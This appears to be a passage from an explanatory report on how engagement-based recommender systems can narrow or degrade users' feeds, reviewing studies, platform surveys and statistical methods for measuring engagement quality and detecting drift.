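Recommending only the most enriching items can fail too. One of the paper's co-authors once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned the DVD unwatched four months later. The co-author eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

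Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple strategy is optimal if the platform knows everything except which outside option the person will have at a given moment. In each round, the platform should recommend the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, counting the enrichment of the outside option whenever the person would choose that instead. Real platforms would have to estimate these values. The proposed method assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one, so the platform can learn about temptation from differences between ratings and choices. The method did better than ones that ignore temptation in simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, but they did not test it on live users. They say the model suits services like Netflix and YouTube better than social feeds, where showing someone a post almost guarantees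 that they consume it.

### When accurate predictions lead to boredom

Both of these models treat people's tastes as fixed. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, summarises a model in which exposure changes them in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. The full paper, *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Knight assumes that people come to enjoy a style by hearing it, up to a point, and then tire of it. A weak response to a song can mean that the song is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of its kind yet.

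A listener might rate a new genre 3 out of 10 at first and 8 after twenty plays (invented figures). The service tries the genre three times, gets a poor response and drops it. It then goes back to an old favourite, which the listener would rate 8 after a rest but only 4 when overplayed. The service's predictions stay accurate throughout. The listener would still rate the new genre 3, because they never hear it enough to change their mind, and they are tired of the favourite.

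Knight identifies two mistakes that lead to this result. One is short-sightedness. A platform may understand how familiarity works but judge its choices over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. The other is treating people's responses as a fixed fact about the content, when the platform's past recommendations helped produce them. A platform that does this settles into what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are right as long as it keeps recommending the same way.

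Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight proves the mistaken platform's exploration rate eventually falls to zero. The platform can end up alternating between a good item that people are sick of and a poor one, without ever learning that people would enjoy the good one again after a break. In Knight's 1,000 simulation trials, moderate prediction errors improved people's long-run enjoyment because they led the platform to pause overplayed items and try unfamiliar ones. Very large errors made things worse because the platform lost too much information about what people like.

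Nobody has tested this on real listeners over the years it would take. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, Aridor and colleagues found that better recommendations also made people rely on recommendations more, which would be surprising if accurate recommendations quickly became monotonous. But the experiment was short by Knight's standards, and it did not measure whether individual viewers got bored.

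If Knight is right, surveys alone won't fix the problem. The listener who gives the new genre a 3 is answering honestly, so an item-level survey would mislead the platform just as a skip does. Surveys can reveal that someone regrets a video they couldn't stop watching, but the platform has to explore to discover a taste that the person has yet to acquire.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

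*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want what an engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person while it collected them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

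The researchers report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Outcome, algorithm's tweets compared with most recent tweets | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
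| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |

In the audit, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and ranking by engagement served them worse than ranking by recency only when the tweets were political. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for retention. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey measured.

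Twitter's internal tests had already shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service. The algorithm did little to show people more of what they said they wanted, so some of that extra time may have been worth little to them. The audit can't establish this, because it measured people's opinions of individual tweets, not of the time they spent.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people want on reflection isn't always what would be best for public debate. A larger pool might have given a better result, since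 half of these tweets came from the engagement ranking and few from the other side may have been civil.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the comparison feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them.

In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values each participant professed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04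 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest replies are partly responsible. Democrats tended to like posts that matched their values (a correlation of 0.25), but their replies had a slight negative correlation with those values (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies also count for much more than likes in the platform's ranking formula. The explanation is plausible but tentative, since the data on participants' own behaviour covers only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

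*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which X users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on wellbeing. This result gives no sign of a benefit to match the extra use, but it is only weak evidence that the extra engagement was worthless, because ranking changes seldom have a measurable effect on something as broad as wellbeing.

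### The case for engagement ranking

People use social media less when companies remove engagement ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Researchers moved consenting users to feeds that mostly showed the newest posts first. Over the next three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In an earlier Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. On Twitter, users the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

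Time spent is weak evidence that people value a feed, since cliffhangers increase it too. A better argument for ranking is that people with chronological feeds also come back less often, and the difference lasts for months or years. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so if ranking brings more people back, it must be giving them something they value on balance. Real people also open apps out of habit, and Cunningham points out that sensitive content often increases both engagement and retention. Even so, a return visit is better evidence of value than a longer session.

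These experiments measure the value of engagement ranking as a whole. A company deciding whether to push engagement up by another 1% needs to know the value of that extra 1%, which can be quite different. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which the more moreish videos are also better. The table shows the calculation with q at 0.9, W at 1, and a value per video of 1.5 + 0.4p.

| p | Videos per session | Utility per session |
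| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Suppose p is 0 without engagement ranking and 0.7 in the current feed. An experiment that switched the ranking off would shorten sessions and reduce utility from 5.5 to 5.0, so the company would be right to keep the ranking. But every increase in p beyond 0.5 has made the user worse off, and the experiment would not show that. Return visits might not show it either, because this user keeps coming back until utility reaches zero. In a real population, people would reach that point at different times, so retention would decline gradually, possibly long after the damage began.

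Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook, where users whose ranking included fewer quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of engagement prediction. The ordinary feeds used many other signals, and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters and variety rules. The researchers measured only the effects on viewers, but people might have started writing different posts if everyone had switched.

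Still, the results are a good reason not to repair a feed by discarding engagement signals. People with chronological feeds used the products less and saw more of some kinds of bad content. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, although Facebook users saw less uncivil language. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more borderline abusive posts, and people in the Twitter audit did not prefer the newest tweets overall. A chronological feed ignores angry replies, but it also ignores likes and reposts, which matched the values of both Democrats and Republicans in Epstein and colleagues' data.

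## Measuring what kind of engagement a system produces

Total engagement can rise because people find more to enjoy or because they find it harder to stop. To tell the difference, a team needs to know how varied each person's viewing is, which actions make up the total, what people report when asked, and how unevenly bad experiences are distributed among users. Each of these measures has different limitations.

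### How widely viewing spreads

Shannon entropy, which the Spotify podcast experiment used, measures how evenly someone's viewing is spread over categories. If pᵢ is the share that goes to topic i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H, measured in bits, is 0 if a person watches only one topic and 2 if they split their time evenly between four. The effective number of topics, 2^H, is easier to picture. It is the number of equally watched topics that would have the same entropy.

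Here is an invented viewer whose habits change over three months.

| | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 40% | 60% |
| Football | 30% | 25% |
| Gardening | 20% | 10% |
| Politics | 10% | 5% |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Effective number of topics | 3.6 | 2.8 |

In March the four topics contribute 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332 bits. In June they contribute 0.442, 0.500, 0.332 and 0.216 bits. The viewer still watches all four topics, so counting topics would not show the change.

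However, the result depends on how the team defines the categories. If it only distinguishes cooking from everything else, the split goes from 40/60 to 60/40 and the entropy doesn't change. If it divides cooking into baking, grilling and vegetarian food, the person's viewing may even appear to have broadened. The last row below assumes that all the cooking videos in March were about baking and those in June were evenly divided between the three.

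| Categories | Effective number, March | Effective number, June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking and everything else | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Four topics | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Four topics, with cooking divided in three | 3.6 | 5.4 |

None of these answers is wrong. The team should choose its categories before it looks at the data and then keep them fixed, because switching to a new labelling model could set off a statistical alarm even if nobody's viewing had changed.

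Entropy also comes out too low when there are few views. If a feed is spread evenly over four topics and someone watches two random videos from it, their effective number of topics averages 1.75. A person who starts watching less will therefore seem to watch a narrower range of topics, unless the team compares equal numbers of views. Entropy doesn't depend on which topics people watch, so it would stay the same if cooking and politics swapped shares.

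Some measures avoid topic labels. One, the generalist-specialist score, uses the positions of songs in a learned space. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, proposes another that uses the recommender's own item embeddings. It adds up the distances between every pair of items in a recommended list, then divides by the largest total possible for a list of that length. A score of 1 means the list is as varied as the catalogue allows. Logé has not tested the measure on data. Retraining the recommender moves the embeddings, so scores from before and after a repair may not be comparable.

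### Which actions make up the total

Engagement is passive when it builds up without the person doing anything, as when the next video starts by itself, and active when it takes a deliberate step. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues generally thought active engagement was more valuable for retention. They favoured high-effort actions, such as a long comment over a short one, and high-intent actions, such as bookmarking an item or following its producer. They also thought time spent on an item was more informative than whether someone saw it. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

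These are mostly practitioners' impressions of what brings people back, which is not quite the same as what people value. People also put effort into angry replies, so tracking comments, saves and follows separately is safer than combining them into one "active" score.

Watch time also includes time that people regret. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) define "hesitation" as uncertainty about whether a recommendation is interesting, and "tolerance" as continuing with it after realising that it isn't. In their surveys, 94% of respondents had hesitated over a recommendation, and about 59% felt frustrated, or felt they had wasted time, after looking at something for a while and finding it uninteresting. Zou and colleagues recruited through a Chinese site for software developers, so the respondents were more technical than most users.

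They then looked for tolerance in behavioural logs. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that led to no purchase and no item saved or added to the cart. On Kuaishou, they looked for people watching a smaller fraction of each video than usual. On both services, higher tolerance was followed by a drop in activity the next week. Some of the Taobao result may be an artefact. Someone who is unusually active on the site one week will make more clicks of every kind, including those that lead to nothing, and will probably click less the next week whatever they thought of the recommendations.

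An experiment on a Chinese video service gives stronger evidence. Zou and colleagues changed the training data so that a click followed by less viewing than usual no longer counted as a full success. Each test group had 80,000 users, and the tests lasted seven days. Next-day retention rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another. Time spent watching fell, so a team that looked only at that measure would have rejected the change.

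Skips are common but ambiguous. A person may skip a video because they dislike it, have seen it before, or got what they wanted in the first few seconds. A "not interested" tap is clearer but much rarer. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few per cent of users use such controls, and that people on Facebook use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

How often people use feedback controls depends partly on defaults and placement, so many users may be dissatisfied even when few tap "not interested". When Instagram users had to turn on a setting to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the setting was on by default, 35% left it on. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through prompts and better placement. After a redesign like that, a surge in "not interested" taps might have nothing to do with the feed. Some people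 also report posts to hurt an opponent.

Return visits also need sorting by whether the person opened the app unprompted or tapped a notification. For example, someone might open an app eight times a week unprompted and twice from notifications, then six times each way after the company starts sending more notifications. Their total sessions have risen by 20%, but their unprompted visits have fallen by a quarter.

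The split is imperfect, because people also open apps out of habit, and a notification may carry a welcome message from a friend. Keeping notifications on is weak evidence of wanting them. Meta's internal documents from 2022, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, describe young users as overwhelmed by changing their notification settings. To learn how many visits notifications cause, a company has to withhold them from a random group of users.

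### Asking about single items

Likes and "not interested" taps come disproportionately from a small, active minority of users, whereas item-level surveys go to a random sample of viewers. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two such surveys that TikTok inserts into its feed. One asks whether the person liked a video they just watched and offers three answers. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if the person has doubts, why. *USM* reports a strong correlation between the share of "like" answers and daily active users but does not quantify it.

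Small changes in wording affect how people answer survey questions. Several of the workshop's participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The survey behind Retentive Relevance asks about coming back for similar content, not just about the item itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different phrasings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial change to the ranking.

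Non-response is a more serious problem. If r is the share of people who answer, then

bias = (1 − r) × (average among non-respondents − average among respondents)

In the case study in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), the response rate was about 0.6%. At that rate, the survey's average is off by about 99.4% of any difference between people who answer and people who don't, and sending out more surveys won't reduce this error.

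TikTok corrects for differences in who answers by training a second model to predict each person's probability of answering, then weighting each answer by one divided by that probability.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers | 100 | 20 |
| "I like it" | 80 | 10 |
| Weight per answer | 10 | 50 |

The raw approval rate is 90 out of 120, or 75%. With the weights it is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%.

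The corrected figure is right only if the light users who answered feel the same as those who didn't, and they may not. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) examined a customer-service chat and estimated that most people who left no rating were probably dissatisfied, unlike those who left one. Yu and colleagues found that weighting improved their satisfaction model's predictions of answers in the quarter of cases where a reply was least likely, raising AUC from 0.71 to 0.855, but they could check this only against people who did reply. They also acknowledge that some people answer at random.

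Because so few people answer, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would say. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, meaning they accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers, though it could do better in some cases. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, a video with an above-average prediction would have about a 56% chance of getting an above-average answer at that correlation.

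Predictions of satisfaction that are only slightly better than chance can still be useful to a ranker, because it makes millions of choices. But they are poor evidence that satisfaction has improved, especially once the system ranks by them. The team needs fresh answers from people on many subjects, since several platforms found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

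### Asking about the whole experience

User-level surveys can detect problems that don't show up in any single item. For example, YouTube has asked viewers whether their homepage had too few videos from new topics or channels, which is a direct question about whether recommendations have become too narrow.

Ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on answers to broader questions about satisfaction or wellbeing. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions". Compared with a holdout group, the number of people who chose the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

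Small changes in satisfaction are hard to detect with surveys. By a standard calculation, a company needs about 6,300 responses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. At a response rate of 0.6%, it would have to show the survey to about a million people per group. For an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, it would have to show it to 26 million per group. A team can therefore learn very little from a flat satisfaction score after an ordinary launch.

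Narrow questions are better than broad ones for detecting how a system affects its users. When Instagram hid like counts in an experiment, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general wellbeing did not change. PetaPixel's *Teenagers in the US Say Social Media Isn’t Particularly Harming Them* (2026) covers a Pew Research Center survey in which only about one in ten teenagers said that Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok had harmed their wellbeing, but 37% of TikTok users said the app disturbed their sleep.

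### Meta's surveys of bad experiences

Meta built a programme on narrow questions, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, or TRIPS. It asked people on Facebook and Instagram about problems such as bullying, nudity, misleading content and fake accounts. Internal pages released by Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explain its three measures:

- Perceived reach is the share of people who saw or experienced the problem in the last seven days.
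- Reputational reach is the share who heard about it from friends or in the news.
- Intensity is how bad the experience was, according to those who had it.

People could also answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago", which Meta did not count towards reach. It offered the option because people who want to mention an older incident might otherwise report it as recent.

Average intensity can mislead because Meta asked about intensity only when people had experienced the problem. If a product change removed the mildest cases of bullying, the average would rise even though nobody was worse off. The two measures can also move separately, as they did in a 2020 experiment where Instagram's recent changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not how many people reported it.

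Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant, helped to create a broader Instagram survey in 2021, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It went to almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group CCDH. According to a slide deck by Meta (2024), later a court exhibit, each person answered questions about five issues chosen at random from 22, and Meta chose the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point between ordinary users and a holdout group. Ordinary users were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violent images but more likely to have concerns about data privacy.

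In the deck, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. The 22 issues included app crashes and too many ads, so this figure is not a rate of serious harm. Bejar told Mark Zuckerberg in an email that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying, but later explained that this was a percentage only of those who had reported some bad experience. The figures in the deck are 14.4% for boys of that age and 8.6% for girls.

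These percentages look very different from prevalence, Meta's official measure of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. From July to September 2021, Instagram users saw bullying or harassment in 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views, Texas Public Radio (2021) reported. In BEEF, 31.1% of people aged 22 to 26 said they had witnessed bullying in the past week.

Both figures can be accurate. If someone sees 1,000 posts a week (an assumption) and bullying posts are scattered at random, a rate of 5.5 in 10,000 gives them a 42% chance of seeing at least one that week. The definitions also differ. Someone told Bejar's 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen" under a post about cars. The comment upset her but was far from breaking Instagram's rules.

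Measured prevalence can also shift when the method changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company's next reports will use AI tools in measuring prevalence, so a jump then might not reflect a change in what people saw.

Outsiders have had little comparable data. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes a joint plan by two researchers who disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. They plan a regular, independent US survey that builds on Meta's questions and would compare platforms.

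### The most exposed few per cent

An average can improve while the people with the biggest problem get a worse feed. In this invented example, a ranking change affects how many diet videos people see each day.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of users | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Most exposed 5% | 20 | 22 |
| Average for all users | 1.95 | 1.86 |

Average exposure falls by almost 5%, but exposure rises by 10% in the group most likely to include someone with an eating disorder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce exposure to "unhealthy" content among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than average exposure.

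A team can track average exposure among the top 5% of users, or the share of users above a fixed limit. The share is easier to explain, but it doesn't show how far above the limit people are. Logé similarly distinguishes between meeting a minimum standard of variety on average and meeting it for every user. Only the second protects a person whose feed has narrowed to one subject.

Survey averages can hide small groups in the same way. When Meta grouped users in BEEF by how much of a creator they were, the rate of being bullied differed by 18.3 percentage points between the most and least affected groups. Creators made up only 5.41% of respondents, so even if their rate had been 18 points higher than everyone else's, the overall rate would have risen by only about one point. The share of people affected by an issue also doesn't show how often it happens to them. Complaints about too many political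 posts ranked 12th of the 22 issues by that share, but 7th once Meta multiplied it by frequency.

Measures of the extremes are noisy. A survey with 1,000 respondents includes only 50 people from the top 5%, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The group also changes. Some people are in it only because of one unusual week, so their exposure will fall the next week even if the company does nothing. Facebook's test on borderline videos dealt with this by comparing heavily exposed users with a control group chosen in the same way.

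The delays in this table are rough estimates for a large platform.

| Indicator | What it reveals | Delay | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of topics | How evenly one person's viewing spreads | Weeks | Depends on the categories; looks too low with few views |
| Distance between items | Variety without topic labels | Weeks | Retraining can change the scale |
| High-effort and high-intent actions | Commitment beyond passive viewing | Days | Angry replies take effort too |
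| Skips and unusually short views | Clicks that people may regret | Hours | Many possible reasons |
| "Not interested" taps | Clear rejection | Days | Few people use them; button design affects the count |
| Unprompted returns | Whether people come back without a reminder | Weeks | Habit |
| Item-level surveys | What people think of specific items | Days to weeks | Wording and non-response |
| Predicted survey answers | Estimated opinion of every item | Immediate | Weak match with real answers |
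| Surveys of recent bad experiences | Share of people affected | Weeks | Memory; personal definitions; repetition left out |
| Broad satisfaction and wellbeing | Overall judgement of the service | Months | Rarely moves enough to detect |
| Exposure of the top 5% | Harm concentrated in a few people | Weeks | Small samples; extreme weeks fade by themselves |

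## Detecting drift and finding out whether the recommender caused it

Nobody can check all of these indicators for every group of users every week, so a platform needs alarms that go off when an indicator changes and a way to find out why it changed. The alarms most platforms already run detect other problems.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses engagement drift

Standard monitoring checks how accurately the model predicts. That accuracy can improve while a feed narrows, because people with narrower habits are easier to predict. For the invented viewer in the last section, the accuracy of a model that always guessed "cooking" would rise from 40% in March to 60% in June with no change to the model.

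Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews 15 detectors that mostly monitor a model's performance, and warns that such methods may miss changes that don't immediately affect performance. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer's *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) argues that a model's errors can't serve as a general drift monitor, because the data can change without affecting the model's decisions. Yeung's *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015) simulated users who rely on recommendations and found that a high score on common accuracy measures didn't necessarily mean the recommendations were accurate or useful.

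In the general procedure that Khan and Sadaoui describe, an alarm also triggers retraining on the most recent data, which can make narrowing worse.

Data-quality monitors check for broken inputs. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes one that runs live at Outbrain, whose recommender makes up to a billion predictions a second. For each model input, the monitor tracks coverage (the share of records that have a value) and cardinality (the number of distinct values), and alerts engineers when either differs too much from an earlier point in time. It caught an important input that had gone missing for a while. But neither measure would change for the viewer in June, because every record would still have a topic and there would still be four topics.

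### Comparing topic shares with a fixed period

The population stability index comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check that new applicants resemble the people on whose records they built a model. It compares each category's current share, Pⱼ, with its share in a reference period, qⱼ:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

| Topic | March | June | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
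| Cooking | 40% | 60% | 0.081 |
| Football | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Gardening | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Politics | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |
| Total | | | 0.194 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes to Lewis the rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. By this rule, this viewer, who has halved their time on two of four topics, has changed a little. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead, and the viewer's value is just below that.

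These thresholds are conventions that ignore how much data there is. With four topics and a reliable reference, chance alone pushes the index above roughly 7.8 divided by the number of views about one time in twenty. That is 0.2 for someone who watched 40 videos, so the viewer's 0.19 might be luck. For 10,000 views it is 0.0008. On large platforms, almost any change is statistically significant, however small. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test finds this change significant, although the index is only 0.0001. A platform can set a more useful threshold by calculating the index for many pairs of past months in which nothing went wrong and seeing how high it gets.

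The index doesn't show the direction of a change. It would also be 0.19 if the viewer went from June's shares back to March's, so a team has to read it alongside the effective number of topics. The team should also calculate the index for individuals or small groups. If half the audience moves from gardening to cooking and the other half from cooking to gardening, everyone's viewing may narrow while the platform's totals stay the same.

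The choice of reference matters even more than the threshold. Suppose the viewer's shares move in equal steps from March to June.

| Month | Index against March | Index against the previous month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| May | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| June | 0.19 | 0.02 |

A rolling reference drifts along with the data, so the measured drift could be 0.02 every month until the feed had only one topic left. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) calls this kind of change incremental and notes that people notice it only over a longer period. Rolling references still catch sudden breakages well, which is what Drifter needs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), on drift in e-commerce data, implements both rolling and fixed references and finds that a fixed one also needs much less computing.

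A team should probably use both. The fixed period should be one when survey results were good, and the team should change it only deliberately. Otherwise someone will eventually change it just to stop the alarms.

### Adding up small declines

The Page-Hinkley test accumulates small deviations, so it can detect a decline that is too slow to stand out in any one week. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, explain that quality engineers have long used the same method under the name CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". To detect a fall in an average, the team updates a running total U each week:

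Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + μ₀ − Xₜ − K)

Here Xₜ is the week's reading, μ₀ is the normal average, and K is a tolerance, usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. The alarm goes off when U exceeds the limit H. *NOMAD* (2025) notes that a lower limit detects drift faster but gives more false alarms.

Suppose the effective number of topics users watch normally averages 3.60, and this average begins to fall by 0.02 a week. With K at 0.05 and H at 0.3, the total stays at zero for two weeks, then grows to 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.36. The alarm goes off in week 8, when the total passes H and the average has fallen to 3.44.

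Franck and colleagues point out that machine-learning versions of the test usually replace the fixed μ₀ with the average of all readings so far. If such a detector starts running in the first week of this decline, its baseline falls too, and the alarm comes in week 14. Since detectors typically restart after each alarm, this could happen often.

Default settings can be useless for weekly averages. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, uses a tolerance of 0.005 and a limit of 50. With those values, a permanent drop of 0.1 topics would take 526 weekly readings, or about ten years, to trigger an alarm. In the library's demonstration, the data jumps once. The detector raises an alarm 15 readings later and a second one about 670 readings after that, although nothing else has changed.

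### Letting the window set itself

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", does not need a reference period. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of past readings and tries dividing it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts ever differ by more than ε, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. For readings between 0 and 1,

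ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ readings, n is their total, and δ controls the rate of false alarms.

To track cooking's share, a team could record 1 for every cooking video watched and 0 for any other. With δ at 0.01 and 1,000 views in each part of its window, the smallest change ADWIN would detect is 11.7 percentage points. With 100,000 views in each part, it would detect a change of 1.3 points. Detecting the viewer's rise from 40% to 60% would take a little over 300 views in each part, so the method suits groups better than individuals. The formula also assumes that readings are independent, which isn't true when someone watches five cooking videos in a row, so real false-alarm rates will be higher than δ.

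ADWIN handles slow change better than a rolling window of fixed length because it keeps old data until there is evidence of a difference. But once it raises an alarm, it discards the earlier viewing data, and the narrower feed becomes its baseline. A team that relies on ADWIN should save the discarded data and keep checking against the fixed reference.

### False alarms

Seasons change what people watch. Žliobaitė counts a seasonal change as drift only when its timing is uncertain, as with the summer peak in ice-cream sales, which depends on the weather. Comparing June with the previous June removes much of the predictable seasonal change, but not the effect of a football tournament held every four years.

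New users can lower the average number of topics watched even if nobody's habits change. If established users watch 3.6 topics and newcomers watch 2.0, the average falls from 3.44 to 3.20 when newcomers grow from 10% to 25% of the audience. Following the same people over time avoids this problem, but departures can then skew the average. In Spotify's data, people with narrow tastes were more likely to leave, and if they drop out of the group, the average for those who remain will rise.

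Catalogue changes can make the stability index infinite, which happens when a topic exists in only one of the two periods. Grouping small and new topics into an "other" category prevents this, as long as that category has some views in both periods.

Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. A team that monitors 200 combinations of country, age group and topic, each with a 1% weekly chance of a false alarm, will get about two a week.

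### When predictions change what they predict

Even when an alarm correctly detects drift, it doesn't show what caused it. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026) describe drift as a mixture of users' behaviour, changes to the system such as a new interface, and events in the outside world. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, consumption narrowed even when nobody followed a recommendation.

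Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, distinguish performative drift, which a model's own predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has any other cause. A recommender causes performative drift when showing more cooking videos leads to more cooking views in the next batch of data. This loop is self-fulfilling. A prediction can also be self-defeating, making the thing it predicts rarer, as when a spam filter drives spammers to change their wording.

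Performative drift can stop before anyone detects it. Once cooking content fills nearly the whole feed, its share can hardly rise further, and the model fits the data it helped create. A drift alarm switched on at this point will not go off.

Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), which works like an experiment with arbitrary predictions. For example, a bank could approve loans only from even-numbered postcodes for a month, then only from odd-numbered ones, and keep alternating. If applications rise each time in whichever postcodes the bank is approving, its decisions must be attracting them, because nothing else alternates on that schedule.

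The method has three stages:

1. It divides the range of one input into groups and assigns a predicted label to each group, ignoring the real model. After a set number of cases, it swaps the labels.
2. For each of these periods, it compares the first cases with the last ones to see whether cases have become more common where the arbitrary label was correct, and does the same where it was wrong.
3. A statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

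Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, running each setting 50 times. In this table, strength is how much a matching prediction raises the weight of the source that produced the case. A higher weight makes similar cases more likely.

| Strength of the effect | Detected, self-defeating loop | Detected, self-fulfilling loop in one of two classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
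| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

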